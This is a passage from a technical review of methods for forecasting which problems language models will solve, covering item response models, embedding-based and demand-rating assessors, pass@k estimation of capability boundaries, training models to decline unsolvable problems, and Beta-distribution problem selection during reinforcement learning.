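The Rasch model ranks problems in the same order for strong and weak language models, because raising θ raises a model's chances on every problem. These scores don't show that limitation. In another experiment, Truong and colleagues estimated a model's ability from 50 questions and predicted its results on 50 others. The AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.5 for giving every question the model's average score. All of that improvement came from the questions' difficulties, since the ability estimate only adjusted the probabilities to the model's general level.

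The 0.83 is higher partly because it also reflects how well the forecaster tells strong models from weak ones. Even in that result, most of the predictive power came from differences between questions. A useful baseline for any forecaster is therefore the share of earlier models that solved the same problem.

Ability can be estimated even for a model that hasn't answered any questions. Truong and colleagues fitted θ as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute, using data from 67 models. The AUROC was 0.82 for models and questions left out of the fitting. Training compute is only a rough guide to ability, but that is enough here because the question difficulties determine the ranking.

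### Estimating difficulty from the text

A new problem has no recorded results, and running dozens of models on it would defeat the purpose of forecasting. Truong and colleagues instead predict its difficulty from a text embedding. They put a short description of the dataset before the question, and Llama-3-8B turns the text into a list e of 4,096 numbers. A linear model then gives the difficulty:

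z = w·e + b

The weights w and the constant b are chosen to make the recorded results of all the models as likely as possible. If the formula gives a new problem a difficulty of 1.5, a model with ability 1 has a 38% chance of solving it and a model with ability 3 has an 82% chance.

Difficulties predicted this way fitted the results about as well as difficulties estimated from the results themselves, in both the training and held-out data. Embeddings from a different model, Mistral 7B, led to the same conclusion. However, this test is fairly lenient, because a forecaster with poor difficulty estimates can still tell strong models from weak ones, and because the datasets are familiar ones where a new question resembles many old ones.

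### How much of a benchmark a forecaster can cover

Another approach is to train a separate classifier for each model that predicts success from the problem's text alone, without estimating ability or difficulty. Researchers call such a classifier an assessor. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for assessors, built from the results of 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. It combines four kinds of text embedding with three classifiers to give 12 assessors per model, or 492 model-assessor pairs.

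*PredictaBoard* scores each pair of model and assessor by the largest share of benchmark questions the model can answer while keeping errors below 20%, 10% or 5%. The assessor ranks the questions by the forecast chance of a correct answer, and the model answers only those above a threshold. The score rewards both a good model and a good assessor, so a model that always fails scores zero even though it is perfectly predictable.

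The calculation below shows how strongly this score depends on ranking. It assumes that the model solves 75% of the questions, about the accuracy of the best model in the study, and that the forecasts follow two bell curves of equal width, one for solved questions and one for unsolved questions.

| Forecaster | At most 20% errors | At most 10% errors | At most 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for every question | 0% | 0% | 0% |
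| AUROC 0.70 | 82% | 24% | 3% |
| AUROC 0.85 | 92% | 67% | 42% |
| Every outcome known in advance | 94% | 83% | 79% |

Most of the actual assessors performed close to chance, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. As the table suggests, the best pairs did well at a 20% error rate, but their coverage fell sharply at 10%. Below 5%, coverage was close to zero for every assessor. The best pair at one error rate was often not the best at another. Coverage was lower still when Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks that the assessors hadn't been trained on.

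In practice, coverage would probably be lower than these scores, because *PredictaBoard* finds the threshold using the test results. A user has to choose one before knowing which answers are right, so must leave some margin for error.

### Rating what a problem demands

An embedding captures a problem's topic and wording, which may have little to do with why a model fails. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each problem on what it requires of the solver. The paper introduces 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the problem is and how much work it involves. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

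GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 problems from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict success from the 19 numbers. They compared it with two assessors that used the text directly. One was a random forest trained on embeddings from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict success.

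The table gives AUROC and then expected calibration error, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Assessor | New problems from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.75 / 0.04 |
| GloVe embeddings | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 / 0.04 | 0.79 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

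On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked problems as well as the demand ratings did. On new benchmarks, the ratings did better, especially in calibration. Training with the ratings took 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. But a language model has to rate every new problem, which could take more computation than letting a small model attempt it.

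The embedding assessor's AUROC of 0.48 on new benchmarks, and of only 0.40 for GPT-4o's results, may be partly due to how the test is set up. When the test leaves out a hard benchmark, the remaining training problems are easier on average, so an assessor that has learned little will give the hard problems higher forecasts than usual. Leaving out an easy benchmark has the opposite effect. Pooling the results can then produce a ranking worse than guessing.

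Demand ratings may not be far better than the assessors in *PredictaBoard*, even though their AUROC was 0.84 and the assessors' best scores were near 0.7. The 0.84 was measured on 63 tasks that range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and success is easier to predict when difficulty varies that much.

In the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested how many of the ratings are necessary. Using a single difficulty rating from 1 to 5, given by GPT-4o, produced an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. Using all 19 ratings raised the AUROC by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only about 0.05 on new benchmarks. Much of the detailed ratings' benefit therefore seems to be specific to the benchmarks in the training data.

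A predictor using only unusualness, amount of work and guessability had an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. None of these three features measures the knowledge or reasoning a problem requires. Features such as a multiple-choice format can predict success well within a fixed set of benchmarks but fail outside it.

The ratings can also replace the single difficulty in the item response formula. Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability aᵢ on each scale as roughly the level at which it solves half the problems, using only problems that demand no more on any other scale. For a problem with demands dᵢ, they calculate sigmoid(aᵢ − dᵢ) for each scale and combine the 18 results with the guessability, u, written as a number from 0 to 1:

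S = [ (Σ sigmoid(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r + u^r) / 19 ]^(1/r)

With r = 1, this is an ordinary average, so high abilities on some scales can make up for a low one on another. Lower values of r give more weight to the scales where the model falls short. The best of the three values tried was r = 0.25, with an AUROC of 0.76. The random forest is more accurate, but this formula shows which demand is responsible for a low forecast. Unlike the Rasch model, it can also rank the same problems differently for two models, for example when one is better at reasoning and the other knows more facts.

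### Human difficulty as a predictor

People often know how hard a task is for other people before any model has tried it. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, uses the time a skilled person needs as its measure of difficulty. The fitted curve has the form

P(success) = sigmoid(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human completion time, β is the steepness and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the item response formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty.

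Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. It then solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about one minute to 64 hours, human time alone predicts success on single attempts with an AUROC of 0.91. If they range only from 15 minutes to four hours, the AUROC is 0.71. If every task takes a person one hour, it is 0.5. Human time can therefore fit a model's results closely over a wide range of lengths but still be poor at separating the tasks near the model's limit, where forecasts matter most.

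The 50% for one-hour tasks is also only an average. The curve would be the same whether every one-hour task had a success rate of 0.5 or the model always solved half of them and never solved the others. If success rates among tasks of equal length were as spread out as on the benchmarks Wang studied, about 41% of the one-hour tasks would have a success rate below 0.1 or above 0.9. Repeated attempts at tasks of similar length would measure this spread.

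Examination difficulty has a similar limitation. In the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, student difficulty ratings were worse than a probe at predicting which problems a model would fail. The demand scales are also defined relative to people, but separately for each ability. For a level-l problem, there is meant to be about a 95% chance that at least one person in a random group of 10^l would solve it. About 3% of people could therefore solve a level-2 problem, and about 0.3% a level-3 problem.

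Problems at the same level on one scale can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Zhou and colleagues found that success fell steeply as the demand for attention rose, so very low and very high levels predicted the outcome well. Success fell much more gradually as the demand for social science knowledge rose. A fact that few people know may appear many times in a model's training data, so the number of people who know it is a weak guide to whether a model will recall it.

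People don't do well at predicting a model's success directly either. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 online challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in which people did only slightly better than guessing when they predicted what GPT-4 could do.

### Does a model forecast its own success better than an outsider?

If models had special knowledge of their own abilities, they should predict their own success better than other models can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Each model first answered the questions in its own words, and a judge model marked the answers against the correct ones. The researchers then fine-tuned a model to predict whether its own answers, or another model's, were correct. They used about 10,000 questions for training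 and about 3,500 for testing.

In one version, the forecaster saw the answer it was judging. A stronger model then has an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge, because it may know the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama3-70B judged its own with 0.788.

The version without the answer is the relevant one for forecasting. The forecaster saw only the question and the name of the model, and the forecast was the probability it gave to the word "yes". The AUROCs were:

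| Model being predicted | Other forecaster | Model's own forecast | Other model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.756 | 0.714 |

Each pair appears in both directions, so differences in the forecasters' general skill cancel out in the average. A model's own forecasts average 0.741, and the other model's average 0.732. This 0.009 advantage is no larger than the difference between the two results for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself, 0.730 and 0.719. Any self-knowledge in these forecasts is therefore too small to matter in practice.

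Xiao and colleagues emphasize accuracy, which is less informative here. Qwen2.5-72B predicted its own results correctly 83.1% of the time, but it answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. For Llama3-70B, the figures were 77.6% and 78.3%. Two forecasters can easily have similar accuracy if neither does better than always predicting success. The AUROCs show that the forecasters still learned something about which questions were harder.

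Fine-tuning may also have hidden some self-knowledge. From 10,000 examples of a model's successes and failures, another model can learn a lot about where the first one fails, and the first model may come to rely on the same patterns instead of its self-knowledge. Most questions are also easy for both models or hard for both, so an AUROC over all questions mainly measures how well a forecaster separates the easy ones from the hard ones. A stricter test would use only the questions that one model solved and the other failed, and check whether each model can predict which ones it solved.

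Other evidence suggests that it matters little which model makes the forecast. Paganelli and colleagues predicted the success of eight model configurations from one small model's activations about as well as from each configuration's own activations. Zhou and colleagues repeated their demand ratings with other models. The AUROC for predicting GPT-4o's results was 0.88 whether GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 rated the problems. With ratings from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, the AUROC was still 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

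If outsiders forecast equally well, one forecaster can learn from many models' records. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models. When forecasting without seeing the answers, it was about two points more accurate than forecasters trained on one model each. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a single random forest on the results of all 15 of their models, it did no better than 15 separate ones.

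### What the records leave out

Item response theory measures a question's difficulty relative to the models in the table. If most of them are weak at arithmetic, arithmetic questions will be rated as hard, even when the forecast is for a model that is good at arithmetic. The choice of models can also change conclusions about the structure of ability. Zhou and colleagues describe two statistical analyses of language models' benchmark results, done only months apart. One found three underlying abilities and the other found one, most likely because they covered different models.

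The choice of tasks matters as much. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, gave language models rows of data about people and other subjects and asked them to predict a missing column. Across 316 such tasks from 31 datasets, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's AUROC. The rest came from differences between columns of the same dataset, so success at predicting one column was a poor guide to success at predicting another.

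Another model's result on the same task was a better predictor. Scores for Llama-3.1-8B accounted for about half of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's scores across datasets. Ren and colleagues also asked models to rate their own likely performance from a description of the task, but these ratings were comparatively unreliable.

Leaked test questions cause a different error. If most models were trained on a question and its answer, most will get it right, and the fit will give it a low difficulty. A newly written question on the same topic will have a similar embedding and so also get a low difficulty, although no model has memorized its answer. Truong and colleagues suggest that difficulty may in general measure how far a question is from the text a model was trained on, but they did not test this. The unusualness scale in the demand ratings is meant to account for memorization, but the rater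 has to judge from the question alone how likely models are to have seen it.

Records also go out of date when a company updates a model without changing its main name. On AIR-Bench, a safety test, Truong and colleagues estimated the abilities of four versions of GPT-3.5 at −0.63, 0.02, 0.79 and 0.99. For a question of difficulty 0, these correspond to success rates from 35% to 73%. Their formula also leaves out the sampling temperature and the wording of the prompt, so changing either can make earlier records less reliable.

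The most serious gap concerns models better than any in the table. For GPT-4o, the demand-based assessor's AUROC was 6 points lower on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks. For o1, the strongest model in the study, it was 14 points lower, at 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this drop to a lack of very hard problems, since o1 solved 84% of the collection and often succeeded even at the highest levels. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so a forecaster for a current model would need harder problems.

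Adding harder problems helps only once some model can solve them. If every model in the table fails a problem, we can tell that it is hard but not how hard, because any sufficiently high difficulty fits the results equally well. Truong and colleagues removed all questions on which every model had the same result. This makes the fit stable but also removes the problems that a stronger model might be the first to solve.

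## Finding the problems a model cannot solve

A model that has failed every attempt at a problem may have no chance of solving it, or may just need more attempts. A model's capability boundary is the line between the problems it can and cannot solve. The boundary depends on the model's budget, which covers how many attempts it gets, how many tokens it may write in each, and which tools it may use.

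Given unlimited attempts, a model would solve almost any problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, although the wait would be impractically long. But a token limit can rule out a solution. If every correct answer takes 6,000 tokens and the limit is 4,096, p is zero.

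Whether a model solves a problem can depend on the tools it has. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. One model gave up on making 151 from eight numbers, explaining that it had no "systematic algorithm or computational aid". A solution exists, and a short search program could find it, so the model might well have succeeded if it could have run code.

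### What a run of failures proves

If a problem has success rate p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The approximation is slightly too high for small n.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on p | Chance that a problem with p = 0.01 fails them all |
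|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 | 92% |
| 32 | 0.089 | 72% |
| 256 | 0.012 | 8% |
| 1,024 | 0.003 | 0.003% |

If a model fails a problem 256 times, that shows only that its chance of solving the problem on each attempt is under about 1.2%. A model with a 1% chance per attempt will fail eight times in a row 92% of the time, but it also has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

Training commonly uses eight attempts per problem, which is too few to reliably identify the problems a model cannot solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 55.2% of the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench within eight attempts (pass@8) and 78.5% within 256 (pass@256). The share left unsolved falls from 44.8% to 21.5%, so about half of the problems that look unsolvable after eight attempts are solvable within 256.

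### Estimating pass@k

Researchers usually locate the boundary with pass@k for a large k. If c of n saved attempts are correct, they estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). This estimate is unbiased because each possible group of k attempts has a (1 − p)^k chance of containing only failures. Averaging over all the groups keeps that expected value and reduces random variation.

The estimator is needed when k is between 1 and n, for example to get pass@64 from 256 saved attempts. When k equals n, it is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Using the measured rate c/n as p can be far off near the boundary. With p = 0.01 and eight attempts, the average estimate of pass@8 is 0.051, while the true value is 0.077.

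When k is larger than the number of attempts n, pass@k has no unbiased estimator. The expected value of anything calculated from n attempts is a polynomial in the success rate p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. Estimating pass@256 from eight attempts therefore requires an assumption about how success rates are distributed.

### Does training add new problems?

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a model solve problems that its base model, the version before this training, could not. They compared base and trained models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. In one set of experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

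| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Results on individual problems show the same pattern. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME contest, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a section of the code benchmark LiveCodeBench, a trained model solved one problem that its base model had not, but failed on four that its base model had solved.

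Some of the correct answers in the contest result could be lucky guesses. Models had 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem, and the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that seemed easy to guess and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They found at least one valid solution from the base model for five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing is much less of a concern in code, where an answer must pass a set of tests.

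The losses may not be inevitable. Reinforce++, one of the six training algorithms compared, scored about half a point above the base model's pass@256 on all three problem sets, though this difference is too small to establish a gain.

### Problems that enter and leave

A total can hide gains if the losses are larger. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, from June 2026, therefore follows individual problems while Qwen2.5-Math-7B trains on competition mathematics for 20 epochs (passes through the data). It counts a problem as solvable if at least one of 256 attempts is correct. Of 976 problems not used in training, the base model could solve 711 and not the other 265. After two epochs, 70 of the 265 had become solvable. By the end, the count was:

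| Change by epoch 20 | Entered the solvable set | Left the solvable set |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 38 | 152 |
| With at least 2 correct answers when solvable | 17 | 91 |
| With at least 5 correct answers when solvable | 3 | 32 |

The lower rows help separate real changes from chance. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed, each of its c correct answers is about equally likely to fall in either test, so the chance that all of them fall in the later one is roughly 1 in 2^c. That chance is about 50% for a single correct answer, which is almost no evidence of a change, and about 3% for five.

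The model's pass@k scores give a rough estimate of how many problems would newly count as solvable by chance. Going from 128 to 256 attempts adds about 38 solvable problems across the same three benchmarks. Another 256 attempts by the unchanged base model would probably solve about 35 problems that the first 256 missed, and miss about as many that the first 256 solved. The 38 newly solvable problems at epoch 20 are close to what chance would produce. The 70 at epoch 2 are about twice that, which suggests some real but mostly temporary gains. The 152 losses are far more than chance would explain.

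The paper also reports experimental evidence that training can produce real gains. Training only on problems the model got wrong in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model on two benchmarks, while training on problems it often solved tended to lower it. This is because more training on a problem the model can already solve within 256 attempts can't add to the set of problems it can solve, but still makes its answers less varied.

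Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, found a similar pattern. More rollouts per problem raised pass@256 when they trained on hard problems and lowered it when they trained on easy ones. Ordinary GRPO also raised average pass@k over the base model, from 37.3% to 48.2% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 51.2% to 58.3% for Qwen3-4B. But k was at most 64 in these comparisons, so the base models might have caught up if given more attempts.

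There is clearer evidence that help from a stronger model can expand the set of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the boundary, and reports a higher pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, expands the boundary. These results don't show that reinforcement learning alone can expand it.

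The evidence that standard training makes a model lose the ability to solve some problems is thus much stronger than the evidence that it lets the model solve new ones. Even a real improvement on a newly solved problem doesn't prove that the base model had no chance of solving it, since training might only have raised p from 0.001 to 0.01.

For forecasting, the problems a model can no longer solve after training matter more than this dispute. After 20 epochs, the trained model failed to solve 379 problems within 256 attempts, but the base model had solved 152 of them. A list of unsolvable problems made before training would have missed those 152, or 40% of the trained model's failures.

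### Detecting failure before the first token

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, trained linear classifiers on the activations at the last token of the prompt. They tested four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. "Unsolvable" meant that the model's one greedy answer was wrong, with a limit of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens depending on the model. The table gives the range of accuracy across models and two types of classifier:

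| Problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four mathematics contests combined | 97–99% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many subjects | 89–96% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 70–89% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 77–94% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 81–94% |

In the first three rows, solved and unsolved problems were equally common, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The contests provided only about 120 problems, and some contests were harder than others. Knowing which contest a problem came from gave 63% to 67% accuracy, and simple features of the text gave 56% to 72%, so the activations did contain more information than either of these. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare the activations with word counts, which had predicted pass@5 on code nearly as well as some of the probes.

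A classifier trained on Humanity's Last Exam also caught 90% to 100% of failures on GSM8K and AIME. But Zhang and colleagues do not report how many solvable problems it flagged in that test, and a classifier that flags every problem would catch every failure.

On coding problems, the balance of confident and uncertain phrases in the first 2% of the reasoning separated solved from unsolved problems with 97% to 100% accuracy. This is hard to use as an early warning because nobody knows where the first 2% ends until the model has finished. The length of the reasoning may also help predict the outcome.

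These accuracies are high, but they concern a single attempt. A problem that the model solves with probability p = 0.4 can easily count as unsolvable under this definition, although the model would probably solve it at least once in five attempts.

### Training models to decline

Reasoning models rarely decline problems they cannot solve unless they are trained to. Guan and colleagues found that five models almost never declined a Countdown puzzle unprompted. Even when instructed to say if they could not solve a puzzle, the models attempted more than 80% of the hardest puzzles they failed.

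The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is below zero when p is less than 0.5. The reward therefore teaches a model to decline problems it would usually fail, including many it could solve in a few attempts. This matches the definition in their analysis, where a problem is unsolvable if the model gets it right in no more than half of several samples.

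The reward alone didn't work for the 8-billion-parameter model, because it almost never declined and so could not learn that declining brought a higher reward. Guan and colleagues solved this by turning failed attempts into examples of declining. Among the Countdown puzzles this model left unsolved, the share it answered wrongly then fell from 65.5% to 7%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 78.6% to 1%. Accuracy rose slightly for both, so they had not simply begun declining puzzles indiscriminately.

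On Sudoku, which was not in the training data, the share of wrong answers fell less, from 89% to 43% and from 80% to 36%. The larger model also solved 6 percentage points fewer puzzles.

Countdown is an unusually favourable test, since a model can check its own arithmetic and see that it has missed the target. The models also declined only after trying, so declining saves users from wrong answers but doesn't predict failure in advance. The smaller model wrote about 6,200 tokens on average for puzzles with eight numbers.

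*ROI-Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to one. It trains a small model to state a difficulty level and to answer "NA" to problems on which none of K sampled answers was correct. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) makes the threshold adjustable, with a line in the prompt that sets how cautious the model should be. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining c, the model should decline whenever p, its chance of answering correctly, is below c. Since c ranges from 0 to 0.8, the model should decline even a problem it would solve 70% of the time when set to be most cautious.

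Some problems contradict themselves, so no amount of compute will solve them. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains models to tell these apart from problems that are only too hard. For puzzles, a program proves that no solution exists. The training raised Qwen3-4B's detection rate from 38.8% to 87.5% overall, but only from 14.8% to 40.4% on altered AIME problems. A model that is good at solving problems may still miss impossible ones. Gemini 3 solved 95% of the ordinary AIME problems but detected only 21% of the contradictory ones.

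A high detection rate can also be misleading. Before any of this training, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B called 86% of the impossible easy mazes unsolvable but solved none of the possible ones.

### Why the boundary is hard to predict

In the middle range, a moderate number of attempts is enough to train and test a forecaster. Fifty attempts at a problem with p = 0.5 usually give an estimate within 0.14 of the true rate. Near the boundary, the forecaster has to distinguish p = 0.01 from p = 0.001, and showing that p is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 failures in a row. Even with only 256 attempts per problem, the researchers in the June 2026 study have to generate about 250,000 answers each time they test a version of the model.

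Unsolvable problems may also be rare. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH-500, which leaves only 19 of the 500 problems unsolved. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags about 17 unsolvable problems and 24 solvable ones, so most of its flags are wrong. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, about 95% of the same classifier's flags would be right.

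Errors in the answer key distort the set of unsolved problems the most. If 1% of the reference answers in MATH-500 were wrong, those five problems could make up a quarter of the unsolved set, and better reasoning would not get them marked correct. Strict marking also makes some solved problems look unsolved. When the June 2026 study accepted a correct answer in any box where a model can put its result, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark.

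A problem can also be wrongly counted as solvable, because one correct answer is enough to move it into the solvable set, even if the model got there by luck. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) finds that rare successes on hard problems often come from shortcuts or accidents. On one geometry problem, the model gave the correct answer, "40", with no reasoning.

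When a token limit cuts off an answer, the failure is weak evidence about the model's ability. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, at least 97% of the answers to problems the models failed ran past 4,096 tokens, the limit in the June 2026 study. Those models had a much higher limit and still failed, so the limit wasn't the cause. But researchers who stop every answer at 4,096 tokens can't tell whether a model was stuck or about to finish.

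## How success estimates are updated during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses only a small part of its problem pool at each step, and the model changes between attempts at the same problem. For example, Qu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 competition problems, with 256 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. Over about 140 steps, each problem came up fewer than five times on average. With random selection, a problem would come up about once every 29 steps.

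To choose the next 256 problems well, the trainer needs an up-to-date success rate for each of the 7,500. Measuring these rates with eight rollouts per problem would take 60,000 rollouts per step, compared with 2,048 for the training itself. Most of the methods below therefore use only the rollouts that training already produces. Early in a run, most problems have no recorded rollouts, a situation called the cold start. Later, most of the recorded rollouts come from older versions of the model.

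### A belief for each problem

MoPPS (Qu et al., July 2025) represents its estimate of each problem's success rate as a separate Beta distribution. The distribution's two parameters, a and b, work like counts of successes and failures. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it narrows as the counts grow. Both parameters normally start at 1, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

After a visit in which s of K rollouts are correct, the update is

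a ← λa + (1 − λ)a₀ + s

b ← λb + (1 − λ)b₀ + (K − s)

where a₀ and b₀ are the starting values and λ is a discount between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, this is ordinary counting. With a smaller λ, older results lose weight at every new visit.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the model solves a new problem in two of eight rollouts. The belief becomes a = 3 and b = 7, with a mean of 0.30. The model improves and solves the problem in six of eight rollouts at the next visit. The new values are a = 8 and b = 6, with a mean of 0.57. Without discounting, they would be 9 and 9, with a mean of 0.50. The discounted estimate is closer to the latest success rate of 0.75, but still well below it.

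At a discount of 0.5, the latest visit to a problem has full weight, the one before it half, and the one before that a quarter. The weighted results for a problem never count for more than 16 rollouts, however often the trainer visits it.

To pick a batch, MoPPS draws one random number from each candidate's belief and takes the problems whose draws are closest to 0.5. This technique is called Thompson sampling. It gives uncertain problems an occasional chance, because a wide belief sometimes produces a draw near 0.5 even if its mean is far away:

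| Results so far (discount 0.5) | Belief (a, b) | Mean | Share of draws between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 20% |
| 0 of 8 | (1, 9) | 0.10 | 1% |
| 2 of 8 | (3, 7) | 0.30 | 21% |
| 2 of 8, then 6 of 8 | (8, 6) | 0.57 | 48% |
| 8 of 8 | (9, 1) | 0.90 | 1% |

A problem that the model has solved in two of eight attempts is about as likely to get a draw near the target as one it has never tried. A problem it has failed in all eight attempts gets such a draw only 1% of the time, although the model has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row on a problem with a true success rate of 0.1.

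The beliefs require almost no computation and also work with training algorithms that sample only one answer per problem. In that case, Qu and colleagues multiply the single result by eight to keep their other settings. One success then produces the same belief as eight successes in eight attempts, so the belief is far more certain than the evidence justifies.

MoPPS updates its distribution over a problem's success rate only when the model attempts that problem during training. A distribution last updated 100 steps ago is therefore as narrow as it was then, even if the model has improved a great deal since.

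### Choosing the discount

A low discount follows changes quickly but relies on few rollouts. A high discount averages over more rollouts but lags behind. The size of both errors follows from the update rule. The table assumes eight rollouts per visit, a success rate near 0.5 that rises by 0.02 between visits, and enough visits for the weights to settle:

| Discount λ | Typical random error | Lag | Both combined |
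|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | Keeps shrinking | Keeps growing | – |

The best discount depends on how fast the model learns. If the success rate rose by 0.05 between visits, the combined error would be 0.13 at a discount of 0.5 and 0.24 at 0.8.

Qu and colleagues used 0.5 for number puzzles and for geometry problems with diagrams, but turned discounting off for the MATH competition problems because training there was relatively stable. Turning it off is also less risky with only five visits per problem, because the oldest results can't outweigh the new ones by much. In a longer run on the same problems, they could.

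Using a single discount for all problems is a compromise because their success rates change differently during training. One problem's success rate may stay near zero throughout, while another's jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 once the model learns a particular method.

### What the error bound guarantees

The MoPPS paper includes a theorem about the estimate's accuracy. Let ε be the gap between the mean of the belief and the true success rate, and suppose that the true rate changes by at most δ per step. At a visit with K rollouts, the new gap satisfies

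ε_new < λ(ε_old + δ) + (1 − λ)/2 + η

with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Kη²). The tolerance η allows for chance in the rollouts.

This guarantee is very weak, although Qu and colleagues take it as evidence that the estimate is reliable. With eight rollouts, η must be 0.48 for the bound to hold with 95% probability. Even if the old estimate was exactly right and the model has not changed, a discount of 0.5 then bounds the estimate's error at 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73.

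Applying the inequality again and again doesn't help. For any discount below 1, the bound settles at

1/2 + (λδ + η)/(1 − λ)

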